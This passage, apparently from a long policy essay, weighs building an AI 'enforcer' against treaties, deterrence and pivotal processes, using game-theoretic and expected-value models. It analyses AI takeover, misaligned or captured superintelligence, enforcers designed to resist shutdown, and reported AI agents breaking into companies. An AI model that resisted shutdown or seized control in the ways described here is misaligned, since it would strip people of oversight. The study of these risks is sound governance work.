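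But a lead of this size allows a slowdown of only months. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Their disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take. Someone who expects it to take only another year has much less reason to want a treaty or an enforcer.

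The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the details of the warning channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

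After that meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". If the two governments kept to this, neither could build an enforcer that used force on its own authority. But the reports mention no inspections or penalties, and the word "major" is open to wide interpretation.

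None of these agreements limits the training of AI. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). MIRI's draft describes a possible path to a full treaty that begins with joint declarations and secure channels between officials. The recent talks could be early steps on that path, or they could equally well go no further.

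The year's events partly test Critch's argument. After AI agents broke into outside companies, developers paused some of their work and presidents discussed the danger, so outsiders do respond to alarming evidence. But as critics of a slow, distributed process would have predicted, by early December their response had produced no binding limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

### One scale of coercion

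Some opponents of an enforcer support a strict treaty. One objection is that a body that inspects every large data centre, keeps track of researchers and bombs those who disobey is also a dangerous concentration of power, which is partly right. To help compare the options, the table orders them by how much they can force people and states to do against their will, and by how hard they would be to end.

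| Option | Who enforces it | What they can do to those who refuse | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology | Mostly nobody | Very little | Funders stop paying |
| Company pledges and the White House accord | The companies themselves | Nothing | A company breaks its promise |
| A national law like Amodei's | A regulator and courts | Ban models within one country | Legislators repeal it |
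| Deterrence | Rival states | Sabotage or bomb large AI projects | States withdraw the threat |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States and China, with other members | Inspect, sanction, seize chips and bomb data centres | The two powers agree, or members leave |
| Night watchman | An AI that follows agreed rules | Destroy weapons and block rival AI | The major powers agree |
| AI Nanny | An AI with preset goals | Whatever its goals allow | It hands over to another AI |

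MIRI's draft treaty is quite coercive. The United States and China can amend it by themselves, while other members can only make recommendations, so most governments would live under rules controlled by two foreign powers. The head of the technical body can immediately tighten the treaty's limits for thirty days. The treaty also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

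*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* replies that the present course is worse, because a private company may build an aligned superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good answer to someone who prefers an unchecked race, but it doesn't show that the treaty is less dangerous than an enforcer.

One argument for the treaty is that it depends on people to enforce it. Inspectors have to visit the sites, officials have to authorise an attack, and pilots have to carry it out. If enough of them refused, the treaty could not be enforced, whereas an AI enforcer with its own robots and weapons could continue. Would-be tyrants have usually needed the cooperation of many others, and a treaty preserves that obstacle. It also leaves two rival governments in place, each with an army and a motive to expose the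 other's abuses. Some risk of capture remains, because the two governments could still conspire against everyone else.

A treaty could also become more coercive after states have signed it, because as the compute needed for AGI falls, its inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites, as an enforcer would. MIRI's draft warns that ordinary consumer computers might eventually be dangerous too, and says that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Governments might then hand the monitoring to AI because people could not keep up, and later let the AI order attacks because people took too long to decide. They would then have an AI enforcer that they had never decided to build. A rule that only people may authorise force would help to prevent this, but it would also slow action against a real threat.

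Less coercive options are not always safer. Deterrence is less coercive than MIRI's treaty because it leaves most researchers and small data centres alone, but without agreed limits or inspections it could more easily start a war by mistake. Company pledges coerce nobody, so they may fail to stop the one developer who poses the danger. Someone who favours an enforcer therefore has to show that the less coercive options would fail more often, or more disastrously, than the enforcer would.

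## Who may decide, and whether to build early or wait

People who favour an enforcer can build and use one as soon as they are able, build one and hold it in reserve, or wait until the danger is clearer. Nobody can build one today, so for now the choice is which projects to fund and prepare. It also matters who decides, because an enforcer would bind everybody on Earth, including people who had no say in it.

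### The case against waiting

Bostrom argues that if the world waits until a black ball comes into view before creating strong surveillance and global governance, both could take far longer to create than the danger would allow. The surveillance he describes would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. International agreements can take decades, because governments have to explain why they want an arrangement, answer objections, bargain over the terms and set up institutions. One country may also change its mind while another is still being persuaded to join.

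His evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could annihilate them, and they could have reduced the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars by giving up most of their weapons. But after decades of effort, they had achieved only limited disarmament.

But the warning might last only hours or days. Bostrom imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing an article, and a blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. The warning time could even be negative if people denied the danger, or if officials could not explain the danger without teaching others how to cause it.

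This argument is currently stronger for a new pathogen than for AGI. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, so governments that were paying attention would probably have more than a few days' notice. But they would have less notice as training came to need less computation. If someone published the weights of a dangerous model, the situation would be close to Bostrom's worst case.

### Holding an enforcer in reserve

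Bostrom's compromise is to develop the capacity for surveillance and interception in advance but use very little of it at first. He admits that even this would bring some of the harm of full use, and in particular might make oppression more likely. He quotes a warning about compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give enormous power to anyone who later abused them. He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

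He suggests reducing the risk by requiring several independent parties to approve before the system can operate, and by showing each official only the information they need. He also argues that a reserve system might lower the overall risk of tyranny, because governments caught unprepared by a terrifying attack might build something much worse in a hurry. In his easy-nukes scenario, he expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

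This argument works only if a crisis is likely enough to cause a system to be built in a panic. Suppose, using invented figures, that a carefully designed reserve system has a 5 per cent chance of leading to tyranny and one built in a panic has a 25 per cent chance. If the chance of such a panic is 30 per cent, the risk of tyranny without a reserve is 7.5 per cent, so the reserve is safer. If the chance of a panic is only 10 per cent, the risk without a reserve is 2.5 per cent, and the reserve doubles it. The two risks are equal when the chance of a panic is 20 per cent.

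An AI enforcer is harder to keep in reserve than a network of cameras. Its builders would have to finish and test the AI, so much of the risk of misalignment would arise before anyone decided to use it. Somebody might also steal a copy. An untried enforcer might fail the first time it was needed, and practicing regularly to prevent that would amount to using it.

Governments could prepare the less dangerous parts instead, such as a register of advanced chips, trained inspectors and the legal authority to close a data centre. Bostrom similarly advises starting with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. Such preparations would shorten the delay in a crisis without creating a machine that could rule the world, though they might not be enough to stop a determined state.

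### What people could learn by waiting

If governments wait, researchers may discover how to align AI reliably, or find that the problem is even harder than they feared. Less coercive measures might turn out to be enough. Waiting also keeps governments from taking an irreversible step because of a mistaken estimate.

Experts can make such mistakes even in a mature science. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, but it did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. An estimate of how a new kind of AI would behave once it controlled the world deserves much less confidence than the physicists' prediction did.

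Waiting can be safer than building now, as another example with invented figures shows. Suppose the unchecked world has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The design for an enforcer is equally likely to be sound, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, or flawed, with a 45 per cent chance. Building it now therefore carries an average risk of 25 per cent, which is lower than the risk of never building it. But if five years of research would reveal whether the design was sound, governments could wait and build the enforcer only if it was. If the unchecked world has a 4 per cent chance of disaster during those five years, the overall risk of waiting is about 19 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for building now.

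Waiting would still be better unless the risk during those five years was above about 16 per cent. But if nobody learned anything from the research, and governments then built the enforcer anyway, waiting would raise the total risk from 25 to 28 per cent. People who want to wait should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and by when. Waiting is also worth less if people could safely switch off an enforcer that turned out badly, because they could then learn by trying one.

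Fear of a rival can make waiting seem impossible. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted humanity to hold off, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. The builders of an enforcer could face the same pressure, even if they would all prefer to wait.

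### The unilateralist's curse

The timing also depends on how many actors can launch an enforcer. Even if most decide to wait, a single one that disagrees can decide for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this makes harmful projects too likely to go ahead, even if every actor cares only about the common good. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

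In their model, each actor estimates a project's unknown true value with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead with a harmful project therefore grows with the number of actors, just as the risk from independent developers does. If five actors could each launch a harmful enforcer, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one launches it is 41 per cent. With twenty actors it is 88 per cent. This can happen even if the actors are not biased towards action, because the actor with the most optimistic error determines whether the project goes ahead.

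The effect is strongest when the decision is close. If an enforcer is only slightly worse than having none, each actor has almost an even chance of misjudging this, and the chance that at least one of five launches it is about 97 per cent. The effect is weaker if the actors make the same errors. If all five rely on one flawed forecast, the chance of a launch is only 10 per cent.

The problem is milder if the project can be reversed, though Bostrom and colleagues note that people may still waste resources undoing it or fight over whether to continue. An enforcer designed to resist being switched off would be among the worst cases.

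The unilateralist's curse also strengthens the argument for an enforcer. Any developer that wrongly thinks its AGI is safe can release it without the others' consent, and a working enforcer would prevent that. But the same reasoning also supports distrusting any individual who volunteers to restrain developers.

### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning, so that anyone who has overlooked a flaw in the enforcer's design may learn of it from the others. But the actors may not know who else could launch an enforcer, may have dangerous secrets they cannot share, or may still disagree after a full discussion.

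An actor can also correct for the curse without coordinating with others. The winner of an auction is usually the bidder who has most overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Likewise, someone about to launch an enforcer should ask what it is likely to be worth given that everyone else who could have launched one has decided not to. In one version of the model, the true value and the errors both typically vary by about one unit. A lone actor should then go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but with two actors each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. People who reason this way largely escape the curse, as the LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues. However, few people can reliably estimate the value of an enforcer, so the exact thresholds are of little practical use.

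Under the last remedy, each actor keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide what to do. Even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, although it would not improve that person's judgement. Bostrom and colleagues suggest more sensible rules, such as obeying existing laws and institutions, holding a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, acting only if most of the others would probably approve. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

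The table compares different rules for five actors, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging the enforcer in either direction.

| Rule | Chance of launching a harmful enforcer | Chance of rejecting a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can launch | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen actor decides | 10% | 10% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

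Requiring everyone to agree reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one mistaken party can then block an enforcer worth building. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. A majority vote does much better here than either requiring unanimity or letting any one party act alone, although people who think a captured enforcer would be worse than an unchecked world may reasonably require more than a bare majority.

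It is less obvious who should vote. If only those able to build an enforcer could vote, the result would favour building one, because some people who thought it a bad idea would never have developed the ability. People without a vote would also have to live with the result. But a state that intends to build an enforcer whatever the others decide has a weak claim to a vote. Deferring to national law does not settle the matter either, because the country with the most favourable view of enforcers could still permit one.

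Critics object that people who acted alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that following their principle throughout history might not have made things better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse merely offset that hostility.

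Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a more useful test. He argues that institutions often control the problem already. A chemist with a promising but possibly harmful drug can usually pass it on for further study, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters most with rare but extreme risks, weak regulation and new technologies, and Armstrong says that future AI combines all three. An enforcer also combines them, and nothing like a drug trial would catch a mistaken launch before it affected the whole world. Ellsberg's example therefore offers little support for launching one alone.

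The model assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, but a Chinese government would not regard an American enforcer as equivalent to its own. This difference could make the problem worse, because a state that preferred to have no enforcer might still build one to keep its rival from doing so.

### Plans that provoke a race or a war

Announcing a plan gives others a chance to object, but it also gives rivals a reason to act before the enforcer is ready. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States should race to build a superintelligence because the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. They reply that if this is true, China and Russia have a motive to sabotage the project, the same motive that the deterrence scheme MAIM relies on. A superintelligence might be able to disable their nuclear weapons, so they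 would have to act before the project was finished and hope to avoid a wider war.

The same reasoning applies more directly to an enforcer, because its purpose is to overrule any state that builds forbidden AI. A promise that it would do nothing else would not reassure a government that expected to be defenceless if the promise was broken. Critch thought that planning a pivotal act would make competing companies more reckless, and governments can respond in far more dangerous ways than companies can.

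Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions under which a state could avoid a serious risk of such a war. Its rivals might not understand what a superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The state might keep its progress secret, but rivals could learn a great deal from its energy use, its purchases and the movements of its researchers. Finally, its rivals might believe they could still win, but that would require a close race in which nobody had time to be careful. Better security could make it harder for rivals to keep pace by stealing the project's work, but that would give them more reason to attack.

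Announcing an enforcer can also start the race it was meant to prevent, even between governments that would rather not build anything. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. If it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at only 5 per cent, the same comparison would favour restraint. Announcing an enforcer could easily raise that estimate from 5 per cent to well above 10.

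They represent the choice as a *trust dilemma*, which Roussel and colleagues' model calls Trust. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold depends on the invented payoffs, but the example shows how even limited confidence in a rival's restraint can prevent a race if both sides consider racing very dangerous.

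Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a sudden and decisive advantage, and that governments would recognise this and respond rationally. They cite a war game in which countries behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players risk nothing by attacking. When only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union used spies and built its own bomb within four years instead of attacking. This precedent suggests that theft and racing are more likely than a strike, though a state facing an enforcer might not expect to have four years.

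Builders should at least prepare for these reactions. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralised AGI project have a geopolitics division to track rivals' progress and plan responses to military threats and the theft of model weights.

### Building it with rivals

If rival states built the enforcer together, each would have less reason to attack it. None would expect to be at another's mercy, and each could check that the others had not secretly made the enforcer loyal to themselves. A joint project would also leave fewer actors able to launch an enforcer alone, if its members gave up their separate projects.

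In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States and eight allies found a project to build AGI. Its data centres would be spread across the member countries, with half in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting the whole would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project after the others had helped to build it.

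The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block a major decision but not make one alone. MacAskill accepts these unequal terms because he doubts that the United States would join otherwise.

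The project would be built jointly by allies rather than rivals. MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, though China could apply to join. If China were outside the project, it would still have the motives for theft and attack that Katzke and Futerman describe, and it would face a stronger coalition. MacAskill acknowledges that a UN-led project would be more likely to include China, but he considers it less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock.

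Bringing China in as an equal would create other dangers. The two countries would learn each other's methods, so if the project broke up, both could continue with better technology than before. A founder that wanted to build a forbidden AGI could also use a kill switch, or any other physical exit, to escape the enforcer. The arrangement would be much safer than a secret national project only if each government expected to gain more from keeping the enforcer running than from leaving.

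### Whether the first AGI project could avoid the decision

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest that building AGI may also mean building an enforcer. If so, people could not build AGI and wait to build an enforcer. The first project to succeed has to decide whom its AGI will obey, and by default that will be the project's leaders. If the AGI quickly improves into a superintelligence, those leaders may be able to disarm every other military without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival system. The project would then be a world government in practice, whether or not it had intended to become one.

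The leaders of an AGI project could give the power back, for example by publishing the model's weights. But that would also be a decision on everyone's behalf, as would doing nothing, and publishing the weights would cause the wide proliferation that an enforcer is supposed to prevent. If MacAskill and Hadshar are right, an AGI project is already a reserve enforcer, with all the dangers of one, even if nobody involved has proposed an enforcer.

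They do not claim this is certain to happen. Progress might be slow, competitors might soon catch up, or other countries might use threats to obtain the model's weights. A company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because its own government could take control of it first. The outcome depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how much of that improvement happens within one project.

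They think this possibility is serious enough to strengthen the case for putting several democracies, rather than a company or a single country, in charge of the first AGI project. Companies' rules were not designed for exercising political power, and a chief executive might ignore the board once the AGI obeyed him. If one of the governments became authoritarian, the others could resist. The arrangement should be explicitly temporary, so that people can design a permanent one later with more time and better advice. MacAskill's draft treaty would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

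Their case for excluding most countries from governing the project is more controversial. They argue that the United States would not accept global democracy, and that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going on to include all eight billion would multiply it by only another 80. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

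The argument from numbers is a reasonable case for including a wide range of moral views, but a much weaker case for legitimacy. A project that represented a few hundred million people would still be deciding for billions who had not consented. MacAskill and Hadshar partly address this by recommending that outsiders receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. But an enforcer could not honestly promise to respect sovereignty completely, because it would have to overrule states that built forbidden AI. It would have to define that exception narrowly and give outsiders some way to hold the project to its promise.

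*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a different way to include outsiders. One or more companies would develop AGI within a framework set by a government, and people around the world could buy shares. It claims this would be more practical than an international project, especially if AGI arrives soon. Shareholding would spread the profits more widely, but it is a poor substitute for a vote on whether a machine may use force, and people who can't afford to invest would have neither shares nor a vote.

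Governments could also agree in advance on when they will decide. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal that the United States pause frontier development for one month when AI reaches defined levels of capability, and invite other nations to draft treaties. Deciding then would let governments use better evidence than they have now, without leaving the decision entirely to whoever builds AGI first. American developers are thought to lead Chinese ones by six or seven months, so they could pause for a month and still be ahead. But arms control treaties usually take much longer than a month to negotiate, so governments would need most of the treaty text, and the means to verify compliance, ready before the pause began.

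## Doing the sum and testing what changes the answer

The usual way to compare the options is by *expected value*, a single number for each, calculated in the same way as w, the expected value of a tyranny. The inputs below are illustrative, not forecasts. They show how the sum works and which assumptions most affect the result.

### The two formulas

The unchecked world can end in three ways: extinction or AI takeover, with probability u and value 0; a global tyranny, with probability t and value w; or a good future worth 1, with the remaining probability, 1 − u − t. Adding these up and simplifying gives:

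Unchecked world = 1 − u − t(1 − w)

The formula for the enforcer follows the order in which things could go wrong. With probability m the enforcer is misaligned, and the outcome is worth 0. If it is aligned, somebody captures it with probability c, and the outcome is worth w. If nobody does, it fails to prevent a catastrophe with probability l, and otherwise a good future follows:

Enforcer = (1 − m)[cw + (1 − c)(1 − l)]

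In the base case, m is 0.1, c is 0.3 and l is 0.05. People have a 20 per cent chance of ending a tyranny (r = 0.2), and a permanent tyranny is slightly better than extinction (v = 0.1). A tyranny is then worth w = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the enforcer is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.674.

If t is 0, the unchecked world is worth 1 − u, so the two options are equal when u is 1 − 0.674, or about 33 per cent. Anyone who accepts the other inputs should prefer the enforcer if they put u above this *break-even risk*, and the unchecked world if they put u below it.

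### Changing one input at a time

The table changes a single input in each row and leaves the others at their base values.

| Change | Value of the enforcer | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 33% |
| m = 0.5 | 0.37 | 63% |
| c = 0.1 | 0.79 | 21% |
| c = 0.5 | 0.55 | 45% |
| l = 0.3 | 0.52 | 48% |
| r = 0.6 | 0.77 | 23% |
| v = 0.5 | 0.76 | 24% |
| v = −1 | 0.44 | 56% |
| t = 0.1 | 0.67 | 25% |

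Raising m by ten percentage points raises the break-even risk by about 7.5 points, and raising c or l by the same amount raises it by about 6. Raising r by ten points lowers it by only 2.4. These four variables must lie between 0 and 1, but v has no lower limit. If v is below about −3, the enforcer is worth less than extinction, and no value of u can make it the better choice while t is 0.

The effect of v also depends on t. In the base case, the enforcer carries a 27 per cent chance of tyranny (0.9 × 0.3). If the unchecked world has the same chance, the two risks of tyranny cancel out, and the break-even risk is 13 per cent whatever v and r are. If t is 40 per cent, a crueller tyranny makes the enforcer look better, because tyranny is more likely without it. The argument against an enforcer therefore requires that the enforcer make tyranny more likely, as well as that tyranny would be terrible.

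Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found a similar reversal when he modelled the best date to launch a superintelligence for people who care less about years further in the future. If a successful launch would only lengthen their lives, this impatience favours waiting, because the extra centuries count for little and an early death counts almost in full. If it would also make life much better, impatience can favour launching sooner. Testing one input at a time can miss such reversals, so it is worth repeating the tests from more than one set of starting assumptions.

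### Inputs that move together

Raising u while leaving m alone is hard to justify, since both depend on how difficult alignment is. At u = 0.9, the enforcer's advantage over the unchecked world is 0.57 if m is 0.1, but only 0.05 if m is 0.8. With the other inputs at their base values, the enforcer is better only if the unchecked world's chance of avoiding catastrophe (1 − u) is less than about three-quarters of the enforcer's chance of being aligned (1 − m). If every developer shares the same flaw, so that m equals u, the enforcer is never better. If ten developers fail independently and m equals each developer's risk of failure, the enforcer is better once that risk is above about 3 per cent.

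There is some evidence that people's beliefs about u and m are correlated. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group would presumably give low values to both u and m, and the second high values. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the clusters may be less distinct among experts in general.

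Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when people combine probabilities that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that u is 5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 90 per cent. The average is 22 per cent, which is far from both values. Someone who had to choose now, with the other inputs at their base values, would still use that average and prefer the unchecked world.

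Research that revealed the true value of u before the choice might therefore be very useful. It would raise the expected value from 0.78 to 0.89, because people could build the enforcer if the danger was high and not build it otherwise. But if m is 0.8 whenever u is 90 per cent, the same research would raise the expected value by only 0.01, because people who learned that they were in great danger would have no good enforcer to build.

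### Adding a pivotal process

Suppose a pivotal process, such as a treaty that grows out of national laws, succeeds with probability 0.4. If it succeeds, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe remains. If it fails, AGI proliferation goes unchecked. With t at 0, the process is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6(1 − u), or 0.36 + 0.6(1 − u).

| u | Unchecked world | Pivotal process | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
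| 20% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The process is better than the unchecked world if u is above 10 per cent, and the enforcer is better than the process only if u is above about 48 per cent. At u = 40 per cent, the process comes first, the enforcer second and the unchecked world last. Someone who compared only the enforcer and the unchecked world would choose the enforcer and miss the better option, the process.

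This result depends on the chance that the process succeeds. If that chance is 20 per cent, the enforcer becomes the better option when u passes 38 per cent. If it is 60 per cent, u has to pass 66 per cent. If the chance is more than 75 per cent, the process is better whatever the value of u.

The table also favours the enforcer, because it includes the chance that the process never happens but assumes that somebody succeeds in building the enforcer. An attempt to build one could also fail and leave the world unchecked. If the enforcer also had only a 40 per cent chance of being built, the process would be better at every value of u, because a successful process is worth 0.9 and a finished enforcer 0.674. Even at a u of 90 per cent, an enforcer project would need a 56 per cent chance of completion to match the process. Supporters of an enforcer might reply that one determined government could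 build it, whereas a treaty needs several governments to agree.

People could also try the process first and build the enforcer only if it failed. That plan is worth 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.674, or 0.76, which is more than the enforcer alone. It would remain better as long as the attempt added less than about a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe. But the enforcer would have to be available when the process failed, and this calculation leaves out the dangers of keeping one in reserve.

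### Three people who disagree

The next table applies the formulas to the views of three imaginary people. The alignment pessimist expects almost any superintelligence to be misaligned, including the enforcer. The critic of concentrated power expects somebody to capture the enforcer and rule cruelly for a very long time. The sceptic thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely under either option.

| | Alignment pessimist | Critic of concentrated power | Sceptic of AI catastrophe |
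|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| t | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| m | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| l | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| r | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| v | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| **Unchecked world** | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| **Enforcer** | 0.15 | −0.14 | 0.76 |
| **Pivotal process** | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The sceptic's figure for the process uses a remaining risk of 1 per cent, because a successful process that left a 10 per cent risk would make the sceptic's world more dangerous.

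The pessimist slightly prefers the enforcer to the unchecked world but strongly prefers the process, which would need only about a 6 per cent chance of success to beat the enforcer. This helps explain why many people who are very frightened of AI campaign for a halt rather than an enforcer. Barnett and Scher, for example, think people can probably avert the risks of superintelligence in principle, but only by moving slowly enough to notice and solve problems, because a race would leave time for only the easiest ones. A hurried enforcer project would have the same problem.

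Yampolskiy's position is more extreme. Field reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent. According to Koçak and colleagues, he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because developers would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. If he is right, the same problem applies to a superintelligent enforcer, so m would also be close to 1.

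The pessimist's verdict on the enforcer therefore depends most on m. If the pessimist came to believe that a careful international project could bring m below about 44 per cent, the enforcer would become the best of the three options. With m at 10 per cent, the enforcer would be worth 0.67, compared with 0.42 for the process. The strongest supporters of an enforcer are likely to believe both that ordinary developers are very dangerous and that one well-run project is not.

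For the critic, c is decisive. The critic would still prefer the unchecked world to the enforcer if u rose to 0.9, which would leave no chance of a good future in the unchecked world, or if v were 0.5, which would make a permanent tyranny fairly tolerable. But if c fell from 60 per cent to below about 15 per cent, the enforcer would be better than the unchecked world, and below about 8 per cent it would be better than the process too. Explaining who would control the enforcer is therefore more likely to persuade the critic than describing the dangers of AI.

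In supporting the process, the critic also assumes that the remaining 10 per cent risk is a risk of extinction. If the risk were instead that the treaty's enforcers became tyrants, the process would be worth 0.69, still more than the unchecked world.

The sceptic disagrees with the others mainly about u. On the sceptic's figures, even a perfect enforcer would gain only 0.03, so arguments about its design hardly matter. If u rose above about 22 per cent and m stayed at 2 per cent, the sceptic would prefer the enforcer to the unchecked world. But evidence that raised u that far would probably raise m as well.

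Evidence might reduce disagreements about u and m. Koçak and colleagues looked for the *root* disagreements about existential risk, those that would remain even if people settled the others. On average, 40.1 per cent concerned cause and effect, 25.7 per cent forecasts, and only 11.1 per cent values. These figures may not apply to arguments about an enforcer, because people differ a good deal about how bad a permanent tyranny would be, whereas hardly anyone defends extinction.

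### What the formulas leave out

The formulas give every good future a value of 1, whether or not an enforcer has delayed AGI, so they leave out the harm a delay could do. In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have about 40 years left on average if nobody ever launches a superintelligence. He supposes that after a safe launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. A launch with a risk x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If a safe launch would give people only 60 years, the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

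Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, leaving future generations for other work. Someone who accepted this view and his figures would have little reason to restrain superintelligence for long. Even an enforcer that never failed would leave them 40 years out of a possible 1,400, a value of about 0.03, so u would have to exceed 97 per cent to justify it. Goertzel's Nanny would avoid most of this loss if it really abolished disease and involuntary death. People who care about the long-run future would put the loss from a delay far lower. As a middle case, suppose a good future under an enforcer is worth 0.8 because the benefits of AGI arrive later. The break-even risk then rises from 33 to 45 per cent.

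The formulas here also can't show when to act, because they hold u and m fixed. In Bostrom's fuller models, the risk of a launch falls as safety research continues, and the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. But his calculations leave out much of what makes an enforcer frightening. He notes that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the future toward totalitarianism, but he doesn't quantify that danger.

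The sum also leaves out other countries' reactions. If the attempt to build an enforcer has a 10 per cent chance of provoking a catastrophic war before anyone finishes it, the enforcer's value falls to 0.61 and the break-even risk rises to 39 per cent. If Critch is right that such a project would make competitors more reckless, a failed attempt would also raise u for everyone.

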